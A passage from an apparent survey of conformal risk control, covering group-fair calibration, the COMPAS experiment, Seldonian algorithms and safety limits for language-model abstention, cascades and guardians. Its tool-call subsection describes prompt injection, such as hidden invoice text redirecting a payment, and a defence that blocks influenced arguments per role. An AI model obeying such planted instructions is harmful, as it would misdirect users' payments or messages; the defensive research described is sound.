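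A limit can also apply to the gap between two groups' average losses. A wider band lowers both averages but may widen the gap. If miss rates fall from 20% and 12% to 10% and 1%, the gap grows from 8 to 9 percentage points. *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (2025) limits gaps of this kind for classifiers that return sets of labels. For one measure, it proves that a suitable setting exists whenever the limit exceeds the largest difference between the groups' label distributions. If a yes-or-no label is "yes" for 40% of one group and 30% of another, that difference is 10 percentage points. *FedCF* (2025), which applies the approach to data held in several places, notes that stricter limits on the gap produce larger prediction sets.

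The user can also limit average over-prediction, E[f(X) − Y | group k]. This quantity can be positive or negative, and errors in opposite directions cancel. Widening a band doesn't change it, so the user has to shift the predictions instead.

### Calibrating each group separately

To limit the error within each group, the user can run conformal risk control separately on each group. If all the data points are exchangeable, the members of any one group are exchangeable with each other, so the original proof works within the group. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, prove this for bounded monotone losses and allow each group its own limit.

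With a maximum loss of 1 and α = 0.05, each group needs at least 19 calibration points. If a group has fewer, the rule defaults to the most cautious setting. For a group that makes up 1% of patients, meeting that minimum takes a calibration set of about 1,900 patients.

Aldirawi and Guo show that no deterministic rule can avoid this problem using only the group's own data. Suppose a group has nine calibration points and α = 0.05. Together with the new point, that makes ten points in random order. Nine have no loss at any setting, and the tenth has a loss of 1 until λ is almost at its maximum. With probability 1/10, the tenth point is the new one, and none of the calibration points has any loss. If the rule then chose a setting below the maximum, the new point could still have a loss of 1 there, and the expected loss would be at least 0.10, which exceeds α. The rule must therefore choose the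 maximum whenever all nine calibration points have no loss at any setting. The result does not cover methods that borrow data from other groups.

Groups just above the minimum size have problems too. With a 5% risk limit, 19 calibration points and a yes-or-no loss, the band's width must equal the group's largest violation. If the scores are independent and continuous, the deployed risk in the group exceeds 10%, twice the limit, for about 14% (0.9¹⁹) of calibration sets. With 30 points, the rule still allows no losses on the calibration points, so the average risk is 1/31, or 3.2%, and the band is wider than the limit requires.

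### Overlapping groups

Separate calibration assumes that each person belongs to one group, but a patient can be both a woman and over 70. Limits on sex and age taken separately can miss a problem in their combination. Suppose the four combinations below are equally common:

| | 70 or under | Over 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.10 | 0 |
| Men | 0 | 0.10 |

A model can have an average risk of 0.05 for women, men, younger patients and older patients, yet a risk of 0.10 for younger women and older men. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) addresses this problem by training classifiers to meet limits on false positives in a family of subgroups at once.

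Calibrating every combination separately soon becomes impractical. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 combinations, which would need at least 19,456 records at α = 0.05 even if patients were spread evenly across them.

A simpler method calibrates each overlapping group as a whole and gives each patient the most cautious setting among their groups. If women need a half-width of 0.04 and patients over 70 need 0.07, women over 70 get 0.07. Every group meets its limit, but women as a group have a lower risk than the limit requires.

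Aldirawi and Guo prove a similar result for sets of labels, where the user reports every label that any group's calibration allows. The excess caution can persist with unlimited data. In one example, where groups are defined by the true label and the loss measures distance on an ordered scale, the risk is 0.06 although the limit is 0.10. They also calibrate the final set directly, with one setting for all groups. This sometimes gives smaller sets, but a group that needs a stricter setting can enlarge the sets for all the others. Neither method was always better in their experiments.

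When groups overlap, keeping each group's risk within a limit does not ensure that the overall risk is within it. For example, three equal parts of a patient population could have risks of 0.10, 0 and 0.10. If one group contains the first two parts and another contains the last two, each group has a risk of 0.05, but the overall risk is 0.067. To prevent this, the user can include the whole population as an extra group.

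For coverage, regression avoids much of the excess caution. The half-width for a patient becomes a sum of numbers, one for each group the patient belongs to:

q(x) = Σ β_G, over all groups G that contain x

Quantile regression fits the β_G by penalising errors above q(x) with weight 1 − α and errors below it with weight α. At the best fit, no small change to any one β_G reduces the total penalty, so roughly a fraction α of each group's errors lie above their thresholds.

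Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, make this guarantee hold at the actual sample size by including the new patient in the regression. The coverage in each group is then at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most

(number of groups)/((n + 1) × the group's share of the population)

With five groups and 999 calibration points, the excess is at most 5 percentage points for a group that makes up 10% of the population. For a group that makes up 1%, the bound is 50 points, which is too loose to rule out intervals that cover everyone in the group.

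*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) fits one regression for everyone instead of doing a new calculation for every patient. Its coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(calibration points per group). Groups can depend on the outcome. Membership can also be a probability, which helps when a dataset does not record a characteristic such as race but other information suggests it.

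### The recidivism experiment

Angelopoulos used regression to remove average over-prediction from COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 that ranks defendants by risk of reoffending and informs bail decisions in the United States. The data came from arrest records in Broward County, Florida. After removing rare groups, Angelopoulos had 6,787 cases and used 1,000 of them for calibration.

The experiment worked as follows:

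1. Divide each COMPAS score by 10 and treat the result, f, as a predicted probability of reoffending.
2. Describe each defendant by five yes-or-no indicators, for Black, White, Hispanic, male and female.
3. Fit a linear regression of the residuals Y − f on these indicators, where Y is 1 if the records show a new offence and 0 otherwise.
4. Add the fitted correction to f.

Least squares makes the residuals within each group sum to zero, so each group's average corrected prediction equals its recorded rate of reoffending among the calibration cases. The stability theorem for non-monotone losses extends this to new cases, with a small allowance for fitting the correction to limited data. Angelopoulos estimated the allowance at 0.0018. Over 100 random splits, the corrected predictions were close to unbiased for all five groups, while the original scores were not. Some of the original bias may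 come from step 1, since a score of 5 was not designed to mean a 50% chance.

Angelopoulos also proves a bound that does not rely on an estimated allowance. For a group with population share p, the average bias is at most

d^(3/2) × M/(μ(n + 1)p)

Here d is the number of indicators, M is the mean absolute error of the corrected predictions, and μ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix that records how often each pair of indicators occurs together. A small μ means some indicators are hard to distinguish, in the data, from a combination of the others.

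The five indicators in the experiment do not meet the theorem's requirement that μ be above zero. Every defendant has exactly one of the three races and one of the two sexes, so the race indicators and the sex indicators both add up to 1, and μ is zero. The variant of the regression designed to under-predict also fails as described, because its conditions contradict each other. It requires an average error of −0.0018 for each indicator, counted over all defendants, so the three race conditions imply an overall error of −0.0054, while the two sex conditions imply −0.0036. Dropping one indicator solves both problems and leaves the ordinary regression's predictions unchanged.

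The bound grows quickly as groups get rarer. It has p in the denominator, and μ cannot exceed the share of any group whose indicator is in the regression, so for the rarest of these groups the bound grows at least as fast as 1/p². With four indicators, a mean absolute error of 0.4 and 1,000 cases, the bound is at least 0.32 for a group of 10% and 1.28 for a group of 5%. The error in a probability cannot exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is uninformative for the smaller group.

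The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, where positive and negative errors cancel, so a court that calibrates once can have a larger bias than the guarantee states. For example, if a group has 100 calibration cases and its residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5, the group's average correction has a standard error of about 0.05.

Zhang, Roth and Zhang (2024), in *Fair Risk Control*, give a more general method that repeatedly finds a group whose bias is too large and shifts the predictions for that group. It can handle many overlapping groups, and it can also limit measures other than bias, such as the share of a polyp that a model misses. The data required grows roughly as 1/α⁴, where α is the tolerance, so halving the tolerance takes about 16 times as much. Rare groups again get weaker protection, because the tolerance applies to a group's bias multiplied by its share of the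 population. With α = 0.01, a group that makes up 5% of the population can have a bias of 0.2.

Predictions can be unbiased only relative to the recorded outcomes. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police record a new offence for every reoffender in one group and for only two thirds of them in the other. The recorded rates are then 30% and 20%, so the regression makes the groups' average predictions differ by ten percentage points. This is the systematic label error discussed earlier.

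Even with perfect records, predictions that are unbiased on average for each group can have different error rates across groups. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend. In the first group, half the people have a true and predicted risk of 0.6 and half have 0.2. In the second, everyone has a true and predicted risk of 0.4. If a court detains people whose predicted risk is at least 0.5, it detains a third of those in the first group who would not have reoffended (20 of every 60), and nobody in the second.

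### Why no method can protect every individual

The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues proves that, when the features are continuous, making groups ever smaller cannot extend the guarantee to each person without assumptions about the data. For example, no method can guarantee at least 90% coverage for patients at every exact value of the features x, whatever the distribution.

1. Pick any x and any outcome y, however implausible, such as a hospital stay of 1,000 days.
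2. Change the distribution slightly, so that with a tiny probability ε a data point is exactly (x, y).
3. Under the new distribution, every patient with features x has outcome y, because no other patient has exactly these features. The method must therefore include y in its interval for x at least 90% of the time.
4. A calibration set of n points looks the same under both distributions, except with probability at most nε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the method must also include y at least 90% of the time under the original distribution.

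This argument works for every y, so the interval must be infinitely long at least 90% of the time.

A user can protect every group above a minimum size, but the prediction intervals become much wider. To keep the miss rate at or below 10% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, the user can run split conformal prediction with an overall limit of 1%. For normally distributed noise and a perfect model, this raises the half-width from 1.64 to 2.58 standard deviations. Another theorem in the textbook implies that, in that case, no method with this guarantee can have shorter intervals on average.

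These results concern unknown outcomes and do not apply to the doctors' rule on cancer stage. A hospital can enforce that rule for every patient by adjusting the model's predictions.

Where outcomes do matter, the user has to choose what to protect. Gibbs and colleagues replace groups with a class of weighting functions and require coverage to hold when the population is reweighted by any function in the class, such as one that gradually gives more weight to older patients. Other methods use data to make the choice. *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* selects the functions from the data and aims for approximate risk control conditional on how difficult each input is. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) trains a network to find groups with poor coverage. The paper acknowledges that these groups may be harder to interpret than groups defined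 by recorded features, which could be a problem for a hospital that has to explain whom its limits protect.

If no group labels are available, a user can limit how unevenly losses fall on individuals. *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (2023) extends risk control to measures of inequality such as the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. If 10 of 100 people have a loss of 1 and the rest have none, the mean loss is 0.1 and the Gini coefficient is 0.9. If everyone has a loss of 0.1, the mean is the same but the coefficient is 0. A model that is equally bad for everyone would satisfy a limit on inequality alone, so the user also needs to limit the mean loss.

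### Seldonian algorithms and audits

A developer who can retrain the model can build these limits into training. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) proposed Seldonian algorithms, in which the user defines unwanted behaviour and sets the largest acceptable probability δ of getting a model that shows it. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) writes the requirement as

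P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here a(D) is the model that algorithm a learns from data D, and g is positive when the model's unfairness exceeds the limit. Like Learn then Test, this gives a high-probability guarantee, but the guarantee covers the training of the model.

A typical Seldonian algorithm trains a candidate on part of the data and uses the rest for a safety test. Suppose false positives in a group must stay below 10%, with δ = 0.05, and the candidate's measured rate is 8%. With 300 test cases, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 7.1 percentage points. The upper bound is 15.1%, so the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". With 10,000 cases, the margin is 1.2 points and the candidate passes. In one linear regression experiment in the 2017 paper, an approximate version of the method needed about 1,500 training points before it returned a model more often than not.

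*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) extends the approach to the later effects of decisions, such as whether a loan leaves the borrower better off. The extension requires historical data on those effects, which cannot be obtained by testing predictions alone.

A user who cannot change the model can still audit it. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) compares a group's average performance with a target and flags the group if the disparity is significantly above a tolerance. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) stresses that a detectable disparity may be too small to matter. For error rates near 20%, an auditor who only tests whether the gap differs significantly from zero would flag a gap of 0.2 percentage points with 500,000 people in each group, but might pass a gap of 10 points with 50 people in each.

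### Choosing a fairness measure

Critics can object that the choice of fairness measure is a value judgement, which no amount of calibration can settle. Arithmetic supports them, because some reasonable measures conflict. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m the share of reoffenders whom the model misses. Counting the people in each category gives

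false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − v)/v] × (1 − m)

If 70% of flagged people reoffend (v = 0.7) and 30% of reoffenders are not flagged (m = 0.3) in each of two groups, but 50% of one group and 30% of the other reoffend, their false positive rates are 30% and 13%. Equalising these rates would require v or m to differ between the groups. A court has to decide whether it matters more that flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups or that people who would not reoffend face the same chance of detention.

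Defenders of these methods can reply that the methods leave this choice to the user and make it explicit. The 2017 paper on Seldonian algorithms considers a user who wants small values of two conflicting measures of discrimination. The algorithm should then return "No Solution Found" with high probability, which signals that the user should drop or relax a requirement. Ordinary training also results in some balance between the measures, but nobody has to state or defend it.

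An explicit measure of bias can still be a poor one. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) points out that equal coverage for women and men can still leave women with low incomes poorly covered. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) tested prediction sets as an aid for people classifying items and found that equalising coverage across groups made the outcomes less fair. This is probably because a group for which the model is less accurate needs larger sets to reach the same coverage, and larger sets are less helpful.

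*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on more datasets, with language models in place of most human participants. It measured how much the sets improved accuracy in each group and treated differences in improvement as unfair. Equal average set size across groups was associated with fairer outcomes, while equal coverage often made outcomes less fair. Both studies used classification tasks, so they do not show whether bands around numerical predictions have the same effect. A hospital could test this by comparing its doctors' decisions with and without the band for each group of patients.

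## Safety limits for language models

Conformal risk control works for a chatbot if the user can adjust a setting that makes the system more cautious, such as the confidence the chatbot needs before it answers. This setting takes the place of an interval, which a user cannot put around text. The calibration rule stays the same as long as more caution never increases the loss.

### Declining to answer

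Language models sometimes make false statements that sound plausible, an error known as hallucination. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) limits such errors by letting the system reply "I don't know". The system computes a confidence score g(X) for each question X and answers only if g(X) is at least a threshold λ. The loss is 1 if the system answers and is wrong, and 0 if it is right or declines. Raising λ can turn an answer into a refusal but never the reverse, so it never increases the loss.

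With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.05, the rule allows four wrong answers, because (4 + 1)/100 = 0.05. Suppose the model would get 12 of the 99 questions wrong if it answered them all. The threshold must then lie just above the fifth-highest confidence score among those 12.

The probability that a model assigns to its whole answer is a poor confidence score for long answers because it depends heavily on length. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues instead generate one main answer and ten additional random answers, then ask the model how many of the ten agree with the main answer. This count cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. The guarantee still holds because such errors also appear in the calibration data and raise the threshold, but the system then declines many questions it would have answered correctly.

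One experiment tested Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023, on puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. The table below shows the average results with α = 0.10 and 3,200 calibration questions. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Confidence score | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Refusals | Wrong answers, share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agreeing answers | 6.5% | 11.2% | 7.3% |
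| Expected number, from the model's probabilities | 8.2% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| Log-probability of the answer | 8.4% | 21.9% | 10.8% |

All three scores met the limit, but the log-probability led to almost twice as many refusals. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, the three scores performed about equally well.

The 10.8% does not break the guarantee, which limits wrong answers as a share of all questions. Someone who reads only the answers given may care more about the last column. The ratio in that column can rise with λ, so controlling it requires one of the methods for non-monotone losses.

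### Abstention as a property

Overman and colleagues express abstention in their framework using two thresholds that the user sets together. The idea is simpler with one threshold. Let the property P contain every function that answers all questions correctly. Let F(x) contain only the model's answer when the system is confident, and every possible answer when it declines. F then accommodates P exactly when every answer the system gives is correct.

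The tester draws a question with a known answer and rejects if the system answers it wrongly. The probability of rejection equals the system's distance from the property, so ρ(ε) = ε. By the main theorem, the probability that the calibrated system answers more than a share ε of questions wrongly is at most α/ε. For α = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, this bound is 25%.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues derive the same bound directly from Markov's inequality and call it rather weak. The property view does not strengthen the bound, but it does show that a refusal plays the same role as a wider interval, since both enlarge the set of outputs until it includes an acceptable one.

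Two thresholds that affect the output in different ways will usually violate the condition for calibrating several parameters together, so it is safer to fix one in advance and calibrate the other.

### Handing over to a second model

Instead of declining, a system can pass a difficult case to a more careful judge. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, combine a Primary model, which pursues the main goal, with a Guardian, which protects a second one. The Guardian can be another model or a person. For each request x with a list of possible replies:

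1. The Primary gives each reply a score.
2. The system keeps every reply whose score is within λ of the highest.
3. If only one reply remains, the system returns it.
4. Otherwise, the Guardian chooses among the remaining replies.

Suppose the Primary scores two replies 0.80 and 0.55 for helpfulness. The system returns the first reply if λ = 0.2, but the Guardian decides if λ = 0.3.

Let g be the Guardian's score, and let C_λ(x) be the set of replies that remain after step 2. The loss is

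L(λ) = max g over all replies − max g over C_λ(x)

The loss measures how much worse the final reply is than the best one available, by the Guardian's scores. It can therefore be zero even if every reply is dangerous. A larger λ keeps more replies, so the best remaining score cannot fall and the loss cannot rise.

Overman and Bayati tested the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which annotators compared two replies to each prompt. They kept 3,552 prompts for which annotators had judged one reply more helpful and the other safer. They instructed GPT-4.1 to score helpfulness and ignore safety. The Guardian was a rule that picked the reply that annotators had rated less harmful on a severity scale from 0 to 3. Each of 30 trials used 500 prompts for calibration and 500 for testing.

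| System | Chose the more helpful reply | Average excess severity | Prompts sent to the Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 51.9% | 0.676 | 0% |
| α = 0.5 | 44.3% | 0.482 | 36% |
| α = 0.3 | 32.5% | 0.245 | 72% |
| α = 0.1 | 21.4% | 0.080 | 92% |
| Guardian alone | 15.6% | 0 | 100% |

Sending prompts to the Guardian at random could also reduce severity to 0.245, but the system would then choose the more helpful reply 28.8% of the time. Calibration gained 3.7 percentage points over random routing at α = 0.3. The published rule adds 1/(n + 1), which assumes a maximum loss of 1, although excess severity can reach 3. With 500 calibration prompts, the correct term is larger by only 0.004.

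The experiment gave the Guardian the annotators' severity ratings for the test prompts. A deployed system would not have such ratings for a new reply, so a person or another model would have to rate it and would make some errors.

In a second experiment, a small model (GPT-4.1 nano) answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and passed uncertain ones to a larger model, the Guardian (GPT-4.1). The small model alone was right 55.9% of the time and the Guardian alone 83.3%. With α = 0.1, the combined system reached 76.6% accuracy at about two thirds of the Guardian's cost, 3.1 percentage points better than random handover at the same cost. With α = 0.25, it was 1.1 points worse than random handover. α limits how far accuracy can fall below the Guardian's, so the total error rate also includes the Guardian's own errors.

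Overman and Bayati also claim that, among rules that set one threshold on the gap between the Primary's scores, theirs comes within order 1/n of the best possible result for the main goal. But in their proof they treat a bound on the average risk as if it held for every calibration set. The chosen threshold varies between calibration sets by an amount of order 1/√n. If overshooting the ideal threshold hurts the main goal and undershooting does not help it, these variations do not cancel, and the shortfall is also of order 1/√n.

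### Limiting the worst answers

An average toxicity rating can look acceptable even when a few answers are very harmful. Suppose 95 of 100 answers have a rating of 0.02 and five have a rating of 0.90. The mean is 0.064, and the 90th percentile is 0.02, which doesn't reflect the five harmful answers at all. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level 0.9 is the average of the worst 10%, which here is (5 × 0.90 + 5 × 0.02)/10 = 0.46.

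Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, limit this kind of average as follows:

1. Sample several answers to each calibration prompt.
2. Have people rate every answer for harm, and compute a cheap machine score for each, for example with the toxicity classifier Detoxify.
3. For each threshold λ, keep the answers whose machine score is below λ. Record the worst human rating among them, or 0 if none remain.
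4. Estimate the CVaR of these ratings across prompts and add a margin for sampling error.
5. Choose the largest λ for which the result is at most α at that λ and every smaller one.

For a new prompt, the system samples answers in the same way and may return any answer that passes the filter. If none passes, it declines to answer. Here a smaller λ is more cautious.

The margin can be large. Suppose that, at some λ, the worst remaining answer has a rating of 0.6 for 50 of 1,000 prompts and 0 for the rest. The estimated CVaR at level 0.9 is 50 × 0.6/100 = 0.30. Chen and colleagues' formula gives a margin of about 0.07 for 95% confidence, so a user with a limit of 0.35 would have to choose a stricter threshold.

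The method remains valid however the machine score differs from the human ratings. A score that matches the ratings poorly only makes the system decline to answer more often. Labelling is the main burden because people must rate every sampled answer to every calibration prompt. With 1,000 prompts and 20 answers each, they must rate 20,000 answers.

Chen and colleagues describe their guarantee as finite-sample, but their main theorem holds only in the limit of many calibration prompts. They also describe more conservative bounds that are valid for small samples. Another option is ordinary conformal risk control, because for any fixed number t,

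CVaR at level β ≤ E[t + max(r − t, 0)/(1 − β)]

where r is the worst rating among the answers that pass the filter. The right side is an expected loss that never rises as the filter becomes stricter. For ratings between 0 and 1, β = 0.9 and t = 0.2, the loss is at most 8.2, so with 999 prompts the correction for the unknown new loss uses up 0.0082 of the limit. This method keeps the average CVaR over calibration sets below α, and it requires t to be no larger than α. The bound is tightest when t is close to the 90th percentile of the ratings.

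### Filtering claims and sampling whole answers

A long answer can contain both true and false claims, so removing some claims may be better than declining to answer. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) applies this to models that describe images. It splits a description into single claims, asks the same model whether each claim is true of the image, and keeps the claims to which the model assigns a high enough probability of "yes". The loss is the share of false claims among those kept.

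This loss can rise as the threshold gets stricter. If the system keeps four claims and one is false, the loss is 25%. If a stricter threshold then removes two of the true claims, the loss rises to 50%. Atabuzzaman and colleagues therefore test each threshold with Hoeffding's inequality and correct for the number of tests. They use 400 calibration images and up to 20,000 thresholds. With a target limit of 0.10 for each test, the corrected limit for all of them is 0.17.

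They call this procedure conformal risk control, although it is a high-probability threshold test in the style of Learn then Test. Many papers on language models use the name this way, so readers have to check which guarantee each paper proves.

Removing claims can also ruin an answer, for example by deleting a step that the rest of a mathematical solution needs. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) instead calibrate the choice of whole answers. Another model scores each claim, assuming the earlier ones are true, and the system multiplies the scores, so three claims scored at 0.9 give 0.73. The system samples only from answers whose product is above a threshold τ.

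A model may have no answer above a strict threshold, so Emmenegger and colleagues add a refusal, which always passes the filter, with a small fixed probability β before filtering. They also replace the loss with an upper bound that never increases with τ, which lets them prove a limit on the expected loss. In the idealised version of their rule, the correction for the new prompt is 1/(β(n + 1)), which uses up 0.02 of the limit when β = 0.1 and n = 499 prompts. On biographies and mathematical problems, the method gave more useful answers than claim filtering at the same target.

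### How many outputs a system must withhold

A system that makes many errors has to withhold many outputs to meet a strict limit. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a simple lower bound. Let μ be the average risk if the model answers everything, and let p be the share of inputs it answers after calibration. The risk among those answers must be at most α, and the risk of a withheld output is at most 1. Therefore

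μ ≤ αp + 1 × (1 − p)

Solving for the share withheld gives

1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

For μ = 0.24 and α = 0.10, any calibration method must withhold at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of the system's outputs. For yes-or-no errors, μ = 0.24 means that 24 of every 100 outputs are wrong. Withholding 15.6 of the wrong outputs leaves 8.4 wrong among the remaining 84.4, or 10%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues instead limit wrong answers as a share of all inputs, which makes the minimum μ − α, or 14%.

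Kotte's figure of 0.24 comes from a 72-billion-parameter model that picks out names of people, places and organisations in news text. A 3-billion-parameter model had an average risk of 0.42 on the same task, so it would have to withhold at least 35.6%. Better models lower this minimum, and the models in the study are small by current standards.

Kotte tried 716 combinations of six models, eight datasets, six confidence scores and risk limits from 0.05 to 0.20. Kotte used high-probability tests that allow a 10% chance of failure and limit the risk among the answers given.

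| Test | Configurations certified |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding bound | 51 (7.1%) |
| Empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the variance of the losses | 72 (10.1%) |
| Betting test, which processes the losses one at a time | 80 (11.2%) |

None of the certified configurations exceeded its limit on the test data in the main run. Almost all of them had losses that varied little. The betting test certified 72 of the 88 configurations with low variance but only 8 of the other 628. The easiest task was extracting data into a fixed format, with an average risk of about 3%. When the limit was relaxed to 0.40, 28% of the configurations for finding names and 13% of those for answering questions were certified.

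The lower bound alone doesn't explain why so few configurations passed. Withholding the 15.6% of outputs with the lowest confidence scores would often be acceptable, but it is enough only if all of those outputs are wrong. On the news text, scores based on word probabilities had an area under the curve of about 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. If a score is no better than chance, the withheld outputs are wrong as often as the rest, so withholding them does not reduce the risk. Agreement between repeated answers was the best score on most datasets, reaching 0.82 on trivia questions.

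### Limits for each part of a tool call

Language models also act through tool calls, which are structured commands to do things like send an email or make a payment. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or message that the model reads. For example, an invoice might contain hidden text that redirects the payment to another account.

Some parts of a call are more dangerous than others. Text from a stranger may reasonably influence the body of an email but should not determine its recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) sorts the arguments of a call into roles, such as target, credential, command and content, and calibrates a separate threshold for each role. A detector estimates how strongly untrusted text influenced an argument, and the system blocks the argument if the estimate exceeds the threshold for its role. The system then uses a trusted value if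 there is one, and otherwise declines or asks for help.

Separate limits are needed, as with groups of patients, because an overall limit of α can allow a risk of α/p in a group that makes up a fraction p of all cases. Targets made up about 12% of all arguments, so an overall limit of 1% could allow violations in about 8% of targets. In one test with an overall limit of 10%, violations that got through made up only 2.9% of all arguments, even though the system had allowed every attacked target.

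With a 1% limit for targets, separate calibration kept violations between 0% and 0.3% across six models, but the systems retained only 9% to 15% of their usefulness on the benchmark's measure. The test also used a detector that could read the attacker's goal, which a deployed detector cannot do.

Rare roles remain a problem. The calibration sets contained at most 22 credentials, and even 22 examples cannot support a limit below 1/23, or 4.3%. Rahman and colleagues combine rare roles into one high-risk group, so the guarantee applies to the group's average and not to credentials alone.

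The limit also depends on how common attacks are, because it applies to the share of violations among all arguments with a role, including those that no one attacked. In the benchmarks, attacks affected 85% to 94% of targets. If attacks affected only 1%, a system that let every attack succeed would still meet a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues therefore also offer calibration on attacked arguments alone, which is more informative when attacks are rare.

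### Limits for each stage of a cascade

A cascade saves money by trying a cheap model first and passing a question to the next model only if the first is not confident enough. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, limit the probability that some stage accepts a wrong answer. At most one stage accepts each question, so

total risk = Σₖ P(stage k accepts the question and is wrong)

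The user can divide the limit α among the stages. If a stage accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, its error rate on the accepted questions is 20%, but its errors count only 0.02 toward α.

Sun and colleagues use one part of the data to find candidate thresholds and another to choose among them. They then check each stage on new data and deploy the cascade only if every stage passes. A failed check shows which stage used too much of the limit. At α = 0.45, a three-model cascade passed on three standard benchmarks. It accepted wrong answers on 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points fewer questions than a cascade with only an overall limit.

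A limit of 0.45 is very loose, since it lets the system accept wrong answers to almost half of all questions. The loss also leaves out questions for which no stage accepts an answer. The system still answers these with its most confident answer, so its full error rate can exceed α.

### Dependence on the judge's labels

Each of these guarantees limits harm or error as recorded by the judge who labelled the calibration data. If the judge misses a harmful answer, calibration treats it as safe. For yes-or-no labels,

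true error rate ≤ error rate the judge records + rate of errors the judge misses

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used this inequality to check their automatic judge, which compares each answer with a reference answer. They inspected 100 answers to the timing puzzles by hand. Two measures based on shared words made 45 and 13 mistakes. They then asked Gemini Pro to rate the similarity of the two answers and counted a rating of at least 7 out of 10 as a match. This method made four mistakes.

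Given the four mistakes, conformal risk control limits the expected rate of missed errors to (4 + 1)/101, or about 5%. A system calibrated to α = 0.10 with this judge is therefore guaranteed a true error rate of at most about 15%. To guarantee a limit of 10%, the user would have to calibrate to about 5%.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to label claims for two of their three tasks. One person checked 372 of these labels and agreed with 86%. The researchers' limit of 0.17 on false claims does not account for labeling errors.

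Human labels can also conflict. In Overman and Bayati's helpfulness experiment, every prompt had one reply marked as more helpful and the other as safer. A Guardian that always picks the reply with the lower severity rating picked the more helpful reply rather than the safer one for 15.6% of prompts. The annotators' safety choices and severity ratings seem to disagree on those prompts, so a system calibrated on one label could break a limit stated in terms of the other.

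Averaging several people's ratings also hides disagreement. If two of ten raters give an answer the maximum toxicity rating of 1 and the others give it 0, its average is 0.2. A limit on the average rating treats this answer the same as one that all ten raters find mildly toxic and rate 0.2.

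## Distribution shift and the choice among equally accurate models

Conformal risk control works for any model that is fixed before the calibration data are used. If a developer trains a survival model with ten different seeds, the guarantee holds for whichever of the ten a hospital receives, even if the hospital doesn't know the seed or how many other models would have scored equally well. Overman and colleagues' method therefore applies to any finished model, including one from an underspecified pipeline.

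However, the guarantee covers only new data that are exchangeable with the calibration data, and D'Amour and colleagues found that equally accurate models often differ most on other data. The two epidemic forecasts, for example, fit the early counts equally well but put the peak at 300,000 and 45,000 infections. Suppose a forecaster holds back nine random days from the first three weeks and uses them to calibrate an interval for each forecast. The forecasts are almost identical on those days, so both intervals get nearly the same half-width, perhaps 30 infections. Each interval contains the count on another random early day with probability at least 90%. But intervals of that width around the two predicted peaks would not overlap, so at least one must miss the true peak. This does not contradict the guarantee, because the peak is not a random draw from the first three weeks.

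Tethered hacking intervals would reveal the disagreement, because they give the range of a prediction across all models whose accuracy is close to the best. Coker, Rudin and King defined them in 2021, and *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes them. For the peak of the epidemic, the range would include both 45,000 and 300,000. But it has no guaranteed probability of containing the true value, since all the models may share an error. A hospital with a single licensed model also can't compute it.

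### Constructed inputs and stress-test data

Users can extend the guarantee by calibrating on inputs they construct. The tester for the doctors' rule, for example, gives the same patient two different tumour stages. Such pairs never occur in ordinary test data, but calibrating on them extends the guarantee to new pairs made in the same way. A contrastive stress test can therefore supply calibration losses, and for rules like this one it needs no recorded outcomes.

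Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the idea to the worst of several changes. For each calibration point, the user computes the loss under every change on a list and keeps the largest. More caution lowers each loss, so it lowers the largest too, and the usual proof applies. The expected loss then stays below α even if an opponent picks the most harmful change on the list for each new input. The tester that records a patient's largest rise between any two stages is an example of this method.

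If the loss depends on the true outcome, the user needs labelled data from the new conditions. For example, the ResNet-50 copies were wrong on about 24% of ordinary images and 80% of pixelated ones. To keep wrong answers below 10% of all images, a copy must withhold at least 14% of its answers on ordinary images and 70% on pixelated ones. The copies also differed on pixelated images, so each needs its own threshold for those images.

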